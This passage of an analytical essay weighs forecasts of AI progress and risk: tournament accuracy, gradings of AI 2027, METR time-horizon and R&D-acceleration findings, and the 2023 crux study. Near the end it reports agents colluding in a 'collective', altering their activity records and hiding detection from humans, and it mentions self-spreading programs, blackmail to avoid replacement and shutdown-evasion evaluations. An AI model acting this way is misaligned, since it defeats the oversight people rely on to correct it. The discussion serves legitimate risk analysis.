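| Gold-level olympiad result by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvement in language models led to all four, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

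By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

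Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the existing trend in a straight line. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and the rules do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, possibly enough to beat the no-change rule but not enough to beat the trend rule. These results don't mean that people can predict AI by assuming no change, because that rule must fail on any test that AI systems are quickly mastering.

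The institute also found no link between participants' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about the long term. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried about existential risks than the least accurate quarter. This was a weak test, because few of the 38 questions concerned AI and the participants differed little in accuracy. Still, neither side can claim the better record. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned of this difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, before the tournament began. Forecasters improve by finding out quickly when they are wrong, but forecasts about existential risk take a long time to check, and nobody is sure which earlier events would show whether they are on track.

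More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts for a single year

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were junior AI professionals, a group that was unusually worried about catastrophe in an earlier comparison of surveys. Epoch AI helped to analyse the survey results.

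| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
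| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey's respondents forecast the benchmarks much better than the tournament's participants had, but they were looking only one year ahead and by then had several years of trends to extend. They were less accurate about revenue and public opinion. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple in a year when it grew 4.8-fold.

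People who thought machines would be able to do every task by 2030 were roughly as accurate in their forecasts as people who expected this later. Epoch AI's explanation is that two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. One may think a system with high scores is close to replacing a researcher, while the other thinks it has only learned to do self-contained exercises.

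Forecasts without probabilities are harder to judge. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions, made from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The predictions had no probabilities attached, so nobody can calculate whether being right 48% of the time was an excellent result for bold predictions or a poor one for safe predictions.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

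Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the essay "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He started with the AI of the time, guessed what would probably happen in the next year, then treated that guess as fact and moved on to the year after. Clara Collier (2026) goes through the resulting forecast with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Daniel Kokotajlo was right about a surprising amount in his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like". He expected training runs costing over $100 million, a struggle between the United States and China over chips, and companies that earned enough from chatbots to cover the cost of training them. He wrote that in 2025 making models bigger would matter less than letting them work for longer before answering, often as groups of agents that check one another. Developers did turn to longer working times and groups of agents.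 His prediction that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots by 2026 was too low.

His worst mistake was predicting that AI propaganda would become so effective that left and right would retreat to separate internets, each with its own technology. This has not happened, and he now admits he was probably wrong, although he adds that people who run covert campaigns don't publish their results. He also expected the shortage of AI chips to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He thought companies would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research instead.

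Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who didn't notice the date on Kokotajlo's essay could mistake it for a slightly garbled history. Alexander was by then one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, but Collier, who calls herself a "sensible moderate" by instinct, was almost as impressed. When she asked Kokotajlo how much the essay should raise her confidence in his later work, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

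People remember Kokotajlo's 2021 essay because its predictions turned out well, and nobody has collected all the other stories people wrote about AI that year. If a hundred people each write a different plausible story, the most accurate one will look impressive even if none of the writers has any special insight. But Kokotajlo explained his reasoning at the time, and several of his correct predictions follow from it. For example, a model that predicts text can generate text, and a model that generates text can write notes to itself and use tools.

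### "AI 2027" and its first grading

The sequel, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others, appeared in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can help with AI research, automates all of its programming early in 2027, and has a superintelligence by the end of that year. The story moves faster than some of its authors expected. Lifland's median forecast for AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030.

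The *AI 2027* scenario includes many numbers so that its authors could check it later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compared the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario, and found that real progress was about 65% as fast overall.

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions held up, including that agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in daily use. The scenario put OpenBrain, its fictional leading AI company, three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the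 real race was closer.

The authors got 65% by averaging the results within each category and then across categories. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors prefer the 65% figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which would dominate a plain average. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that benchmarks and data centres were raising the average, while the measure that mattered most to the story, how much AI speeds up AI research, was far behind. The authors replied that this number was low mainly because they had changed their minds about how much AI was helping researchers when the story began.

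Both points are fair. A broader problem is that the authors graded their own work, choosing the measures, the weights and how to read each ambiguous sentence. But they published a spreadsheet of every prediction, so critics could redo the calculation.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

One of the scenario's measures is the "time horizon" reported by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The 80% time horizon is shorter because the model has to be more reliable. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the 80% figures were roughly a fifth of the 50% figures, and that both had been doubling about every seven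 months.

Mixing 50% and 80% time horizons makes AI seem to have jumped forward or fallen behind. METR's 50% time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours. Two months later, the longest 80% time horizon was only an hour and a half.

*AI 2027* used the 80% version. In the February grading, real progress was going at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' model. The graph they published in 2025 contained an error, and progress was going at 0.66 times the pace shown there. The 0.66 figure is the right one for judging the forecast that readers saw.

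In the same central run, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, was much more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panellists surveyed in April and May expected 3.4 hours by the same date, and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

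The panel's forecast for December had almost come true by May. The scenario's figure of 120 hours was still more than five doublings away, and even a doubling every four months would allow only about two by the end of the year. So the cautious forecasters underestimated the pace of progress on this measure, and the scenario greatly overestimated it.

These measurements are rough. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR says in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. The kind of task matters too. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a Redwood Research post about software engineering, says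 its author was clearly mistaken to expect time horizons to be about four times longer on tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. He now thinks they are around 20 times longer.

### Later gradings and METR's report on Anthropic

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the scenario again and estimated that real progress was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as the summary figure. Some of the apparent improvement since February may come from the removal of old predictions, including the one about SWE-bench Verified. The group considers the scenario's section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, very accurate. The section on the middle of the year did worse. In it, China's government merges the country's AI projects and gives them vast computing power, but the group saw no sign of this. OpenBrain also protects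 itself well against criminals and disloyal staff. The group doubted that real companies had managed this, since their security could not keep out current AI agents.

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an index of benchmark scores showed the company's models improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that the rate had about doubled, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

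Five days later the AI Futures Project announced that the "intelligence explosion" would probably happen in 2027 after all. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lifland's conclusion that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland's median date for an AI that can take over AI research had been about 2030, and he moved it to 2027.

The report had this effect because, under simple assumptions, its figure implies that AI is speeding up software research well beyond what *AI 2027* described. In that scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's figure is also 1.9, but it covers all progress, including progress from using more chips, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If half of normal progress comes from better software and half from more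 computing power, and the computing half hasn't accelerated, then software must be improving 2.8 times as fast for total progress to run at 1.9 times its old speed. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, its help alone would make software progress about 2.4 times as fast, compared with the scenario's 1.9 for that date.

The research speed-up had therefore gone from being the measure furthest behind the scenario in February to the one ahead of it. This doesn't contradict the 75% from August, because progress can be behind the scenario on valuations and China but ahead of it on research. The earlier gradings also covered many predictions about several companies, while METR studied a single company, including its unreleased models.

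Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version of METR's report, along with much of the evidence that METR found most convincing. This is a serious limitation, because outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on this point more than METR would like.

Most forecasters who follow the subject closely had expected less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Kokotajlo had given a result like this about a 4% chance. Mowshowitz thinks they should have believed what the companies were already saying. He also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

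### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. These Millennium Prize Problems make a good test for forecasters because they are hard, and mathematicians can agree on whether a proof is correct.

LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040 (Tetlock and Karger, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). That survey was answered by 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025 (the institute's *Wave 2*, 2025). The panel's figure for 2030 was 20% (Bazir, *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*). In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, according to Astral Codex Ten.

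As Mowshowitz and others reported in November, Claude and Levent Alpöge then proved the Riemann hypothesis, 14 months after the panel's survey closed. If the experts' 20% had been spread evenly over the years to 2030, the chance of a proof within 14 months would have been 5% or 6%, close to the summer forecast. Under both forecasts, a proof was possible but very unlikely to come so soon.

Whether the proof settles a forecast depends on the forecast's exact wording. The proof clearly meets the panel's condition, since Claude did at least assist substantially. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter, requiring the AI to work on its own and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Alpöge guided the work, so this proof seems to fail the first condition even if a journal publishes it. Before the proof, the 17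 people who had answered gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of success before 2030. On another Metaculus question, written by the user isinlor (2020), the forecast was a 38% chance that AI would solve whichever of the problems was solved next. Forecasters could disagree about whether a proof by a mathematician and a model together counts.

If an event happens after being given a 5% chance, that alone is weak evidence of poor forecasting. The olympiad result, which the tournament's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, strengthens the suspicion. If the two events were unrelated and both probabilities were well calibrated, both events would happen only about once in 870 tries. But that figure overstates the evidence, because the events are related and people pick out such examples for being surprising.

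Astral Codex Ten describes two explanations from forecasting experts for why forecasters underestimated AI. Some think the forecasters made a single large error. AI abilities tend to rise together, so people who underestimated AI between 2022 and 2026 would be wrong on many questions at once, and these experts see no reason to expect the same error in future. Others suspect that the usual forecasting method doesn't work for AI. Good forecasters normally start with how often similar things have happened and make small adjustments, which works poorly in a field where computing power and results keep growing exponentially.

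The AI Digest survey is some evidence against both explanations in their simplest forms. Its respondents were nearly right on two benchmarks and too optimistic about a third, so forecasters do not always underestimate AI. Their task was easier because the period was short and they could extend a recent trend. Forecasters of a first success, such as a proof of a famous conjecture, have no such trend to extend, because the score stays at zero until it happens.

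### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Most estimates of existential risk look decades ahead, and very few forecasts of that length are old enough to check. Tetlock and three colleagues published the best-known test of such forecasts in 2023. It used probabilities that specialists and generalists gave in 1988 and 1997 for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Some questions were about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and others were about which borders would change.

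The specialists beat the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also declined faster over time. Expert knowledge can therefore be useful over long periods, at least on some subjects. A country needs years to build a nuclear programme, so someone who knows which governments have the reactors, the scientists and the motive has an advantage.

Astral Codex Ten calls this study the "lone bright spot" in research on long-range forecasting, but it gives limited reason to trust long-range forecasts about AI, because the researchers deliberately chose things that seldom change. Few borders move in any given year, so a forecaster who expects little change will usually be right. AI has changed a great deal in just the four years since the tournament.

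### Speed and outcome

Almost all of these forecasts are about how fast AI would improve. Speed matters to the dispute about superintelligence because people who underestimated it have had less time to prepare than they expected. But someone could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about whether people will control the systems that achieve them. For example, *AI 2027* has two endings that share the same events until late 2027. In one, AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, people keep control and become very rich. Grading the predictions that the endings share cannot show which ending is more likely.

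The tournament gives a rough measure of how much of the disagreement is about how soon AGI will arrive. In a survey afterwards, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. Superforecasters who have since become convinced that AGI is coming soon have a reason to raise their estimates, but by their own earlier reasoning they should raise them to around 1% rather than to the experts' level.

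A few of the forecasts that have come due concern harm, and they did not all err in the same direction. Kokotajlo overestimated AI propaganda. The AI Digest's respondents gave only a 30% chance that in 2025 OpenAI would raise, from medium to high, its rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 chatbots would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless a user encouraged them. Its authors call Grok's "MechaHitler" episode a possible counterexample, though users had partly provoked it.

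Even fewer forecasts of AI's benefits can be checked yet, because Amodei's forecasts of cures for most major diseases are for the 2030s.

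## Early signs that would favour one side

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute looked for early events that could help settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe. It brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk and gave them eight weeks to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on a larger question. The answers had to be available by 2030.

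### Eight weeks of argument

The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued in an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with a member of the other group.

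The larger question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined such a catastrophe more narrowly than most writers do, as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled over billions of living people would not count.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how politicians and the public had responded to AI risk, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median was 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group, so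 whether a few people would survive was not their main disagreement.

The groups probably didn't disagree because of a misunderstanding, since by the end each could list most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the sceptics described the concerned group's case, they left out its argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Lifland made the same point about Carlsmith's calculation.

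### What a sign is worth

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes. The group then made forecasts on 33 of the most promising, spending about ten minutes on each, and about an hour on each of four questions. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. From these answers and each person's overall estimate of catastrophe, the organisers could calculate that person's probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

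They ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. An event that would change someone's mind completely has little value if it is almost impossible, and so does a likely event that would change nothing. The calculation starts from a standard measure of uncertainty. For a probability *p*, it is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

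This is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. It is also the average logarithmic penalty that a forecaster who believes *p* should expect. The value of a question is the average amount by which its answer would reduce this uncertainty:

value = *H*(*P*) − [*c* × *H*(*P*₁) + (1 − *c*) × *H*(*P*₀)].

Here *P* is the person's current estimate of the chance of catastrophe, *c* is the chance that the event happens, and the person's estimate would become *P*₁ if it did happen or *P*₀ if it didn't.

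Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of a certain sign at 35%. If the sign appeared, she would raise her estimate to 28%, and if it didn't, she would lower it to 15.7%. Her uncertainty, calculated with base-10 logarithms, is 0.217 now and would average 0.213 afterwards. Learning whether the sign appears is therefore worth about 0.0045 to her, or 2% of what she would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

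That is a good question by the study's standards. The concerned group's most valuable question gave its median member 2.4% of the value of an oracle, and the sceptics' gave theirs 1.15%. Participants' own favourite questions scored higher, with medians of 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. The table shows the median forecasts for seven of the questions. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they do not average out exactly.

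| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
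| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| The American economy grows by 4% a year or more | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

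For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Participants may simply have been deferring to those people, but they may also have reasoned that those people would change their minds only if they learned something important. Each group gave much less weight to the other group's authorities. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median sceptic's forecast would not change. Christiano and Soares are two of the five, and neither has sounded much less worried since. If neither halves his estimate, the other three would all have to halve theirs to meet that condition.

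Some of the most discussed signs turned out to be of little use for deciding between the two sides. Economic growth of 4% a year would not change either group's median estimate of catastrophe. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which should satisfy almost any version of the question about mathematics. The sceptics had thought such a success twice as likely as the concerned group did, and neither group expected it to change their estimates of catastrophe much.

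The forecasts were sometimes unstable. Participants answered two versions of a question about AI killing large and growing numbers of people in separate events. If these events happened, the concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the version they spent an hour on. The second figure was below their starting estimate. Such disasters might mean that AI was out of control, or they might frighten governments into acting in time.

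### Conditional trees

In a companion project at the institute, researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find better questions. Each interviewee named a plausible event that would greatly change their estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI, then, supposing it had happened, a later event that would change the estimate again. These sequences of events form the branches of a "conditional tree". In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) turned the responses into 75 questions and asked eight superforecasters to estimate how much they would learn from the answer to each.

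They compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average.

The best question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.3% of an oracle's value. A question about AI systems taking basic freedoms from people by 2030 came second, at 3.6%. AI stopping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election would be one example. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%, and a well-known bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test, by passing for human in conversation, scored 0.27%.

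Quick guesses by eight people about very unlikely events cannot establish a reliable ranking. All eight were relatively sceptical, and they cared more about concrete harm, while the experts put more weight on advanced capabilities and alignment. But a twentyfold difference between the best questions suggests that forecasters have put much of their effort into events from which they would learn little about extinction. In August 2024 the institute posted four of the more informative questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, in *Conditional Trees* (2024), along with questions about how each event would affect the risk of extinction.

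### The best crux and the 5%

The 2023 study also measured how much the answer to each question would reduce disagreement between every possible pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, since a question can be informative to both groups without bringing them closer together. The question that clearly did best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild". One of the two versions of this question would reduce disagreement more than any other question for 49 of the 121 pairs.

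Rosenberg and colleagues work through a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and would barely react to it. Yael gave it a 31.5% chance, and would raise the catastrophe estimate to 30.5% if it came and lower it to 19.4% if it didn't. The gap would grow to about 30 points or shrink to about 19. If the finding has a 22% chance, a compromise between their forecasts, the average gap afterwards would be 21.7 points, one point less than before. The study's own measure, which uses logarithmic scores, gives a reduction of about 5%.

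Most of the convergence would come from the concerned group worrying less if 2030 ended without the finding, because they would have seen years of progress without the abilities they feared. The median sceptic would become ten times as worried if the finding were made, but gave it only a 1% chance.

### Why shared evidence can leave the gap open

An invented example, with numbers that do not come from the study, shows why one sign does so little. Suppose everyone agrees that a certain sign has a 90% chance of appearing if catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the sign appears, someone who started at 20% should move to

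(0.20 × 0.9) ÷ (0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.3) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 43%.

The same calculation gives the other figures:

| | Starting at 20% | Starting at 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| The sign appears | 43% | 0.36% |
| The sign does not appear | 3.4% | 0.02% |

If the sign appears, the gap between the two people's estimates grows from 20 percentage points to more than 42, even though both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. If it doesn't appear, the gap shrinks to about three points.

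The sign triples both people's odds and its absence divides them by seven, so the ratio between their odds stays the same. The first person starts with odds of 1 to 4 and the second with odds of about 1 to 832, a ratio of 208. Five independent signs of this strength would raise the second person's probability to about 23%, close to the first person's starting 20%, but would also raise the first person's to above 98%.

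Neither of them can expect the sign to change their forecast on average. The person at 20% sees a 42% chance that the sign appears, which would raise their forecast to 43%, and a 58% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 3.4%. Weighted by those chances, the two forecasts average 20%. By the same logic, a sceptic at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that when people disagree this much, probably no single question would bring them much closer on average. It did not ask about combinations of signs, though several related events could have a larger effect together.

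Participants also disagreed about what the signs meant. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. If this happened, ten of the 22 participants would worry more about catastrophe, eight would worry less, and four would not change their estimates. Some saw such growth as evidence that people could control very powerful AI, and others saw it as evidence that dangerous AI was near. Each group included people with both views. A few concerned participants would find the evaluator's discovery reassuring, because it would show that testers could catch a dangerous system early.

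Part of the gap also concerns events long after 2030. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. A sceptic who expects trouble in the twenty-third century would therefore learn little if none had occurred by 2030.

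### The AI of 2025 and 2026

Some laboratory findings bear on the abilities in the evaluator question. Yudkowsky and Soares's list of worrying incidents, which Barnett and colleagues quote, includes a model that wrote self-spreading programs and left messages for itself. This shows that a model can behave this way when researchers set up the right conditions, but not that one could keep itself running outside a laboratory.

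The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 was more serious because it affected a real company. According to *AI's real danger is not the future*, an article in The Indian Express, hundreds of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate and formed what they called a "collective". Some tried to alter the record of what they had done. Others gave up their own runs to tell the rest how people had detected them. None alerted a human, and people did not notice for weeks.

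The incident counts somewhat in favour of the concerned group's forecasts. People who gave the full finding a 1% chance by the end of 2030 should be more surprised to see some of its ingredients in 2026 than people who gave it 25%. Breaking into other computers could help an AI system acquire resources, and hiding evidence could help it avoid shutdown. But neither amounts to copying itself onto machines its developer cannot reach, or staying active after people try to stop it. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm might take over the internet, so he presumably thought this one could not.

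Even a positive answer might be weaker evidence than it seems. An AI system might pass a loose test of avoiding shutdown by renting computers from several companies and starting a new copy whenever someone shut down an old one. A strict test might require it to take over well-defended data centres. One sceptic in the study pointed out that a model could have all three abilities in a very weak form and never harm anyone, and that discovering them would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

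Other evidence is reassuring. Barnett and colleagues note that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and that developers keep giving it new tools. Serious misconduct remains rare. If training usually produced arbitrary goals that models could not hide, people should have seen far more trouble by now. This is good evidence against that version of the danger argument, and it suggests that training usually produces the conduct developers want in ordinary use.

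Obedience in everyday use is weaker evidence about systems that could gain a lot from a single act of disobedience. Suppose one task in a million ended in deliberate sabotage. A person who used AI ten times a day would probably never see it, but a company whose agents carried out ten million tasks a day would have about ten cases daily. The harm would depend on what the agents could reach and how quickly people noticed.

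AI has also not caused anything like the escalating mass deaths described in the 2023 study. This is weak evidence, because even the concerned group gave those events only a 5% to 9% chance of happening by 2030.

### Alien drives or human faults

Soares sees misconduct by current AI systems as an early form of what would make a superintelligence lethal. He says on the podcast Clearer Thinking that AI trying to escape in a laboratory can seem "kind of cute", since it isn't close to succeeding, but he thinks people are already seeing signs of "weird alien drives". He argues that much smarter systems with such drives would rearrange the world for their own purposes, and people would die as a side effect.

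Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are human faults. They also note that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest they favour making people more intelligent, and argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AI that resembled humans morally. But people's bad motives do limited damage partly because no one is much more capable than everyone else combined or can make a million copies of themselves. A human-like desire for power could be disastrous in a system without those limits.

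The two sides also disagree about "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions. Models sometimes respond to them very strangely, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this indicates how a smarter AI might act in unfamiliar surroundings. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to operate in surroundings chosen to trip it up. This is a fair criticism of treating jailbreaks as typical, but hostile users would probably try to trip up any superintelligence they could reach, and a rapidly changing world could put it in strange situations that nobody had designed.

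An incident favours one explanation over another only if it was more likely under that explanation. A model that blackmails someone to avoid replacement might be imitating stories in its training text, or might have worked out that it can't finish its task if it is replaced. The blackmail is about equally likely under both explanations. Researchers could try to separate them by training similar models with and without stories about rebellious machines. If the misconduct largely disappeared without the stories, imitation would be the better explanation. If it continued and grew with the rewards for finishing tasks, the problem would lie in the training methods. The second result would be more worrying, because developers could not fix the problem just by choosing better training text.

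Some failures have nothing to do with an AI's drives. The Indian Express also describes a coding agent that destroyed about 15% of an Indian heritage project's records because of a mistaken command. When the agent noticed and tried to stop the deletion, its own safety system blocked it twice. Accidents like this are a reason to keep backups and limit what agents can delete, but they are hardly evidence about what a superintelligence would want.

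### Irving's case for acting without an answer

In an October 2026 TIME essay, Geoffrey Irving argues that people should pause AI development now rather than wait for such questions to be settled. Human survival depends on what AI will be able to do, what it will be motivated to do and how people act. His 50% estimate of human extinction is a rough figure that reflects the fact that several of the most basic debates about the future and safety of AI are still open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course.

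The 2023 study supports him on one point. He expects the next two to ten years to decide the outcome, and one of the study's best cruxes would remove only about 5% of the disagreement by 2030. Some of the sceptics also agreed that people could act without settling the dispute. One wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance were both "too damn high" and called for the same policy response.

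But the study measured how much participants expected to learn, and the most important discoveries may be ones nobody expected. The concerned group also thought the dispute could be settled in time. A theoretical solution to alignment would have lowered their median to 2%, although they saw only a 5% chance of one by 2030.

Irving's uncertainty does not by itself justify a pause either. Open debates are a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure of safety or of disaster, but they are consistent with many probabilities of disaster besides 50%. The case for a pause also requires evidence that the extra time would make AI safer, and people disagree about that.

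Barnett and colleagues took the opposing view in November 2025, almost a year before Irving's essay, arguing that failures in weaker systems will teach developers enough. They expect AI to become safer in this way, as cars, planes and electricity did. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to enslaved dragons, which would roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison because dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to tame.

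Both sides can cite the Hugging Face incident as evidence. It did not cause a catastrophe, and people can learn from it before AI becomes more capable, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But the agents operated for weeks before anyone noticed, and a more capable group could do far more damage in that time. Learning from failures works only if people detect them before the damage is irreversible and if the correction still works on the next model.

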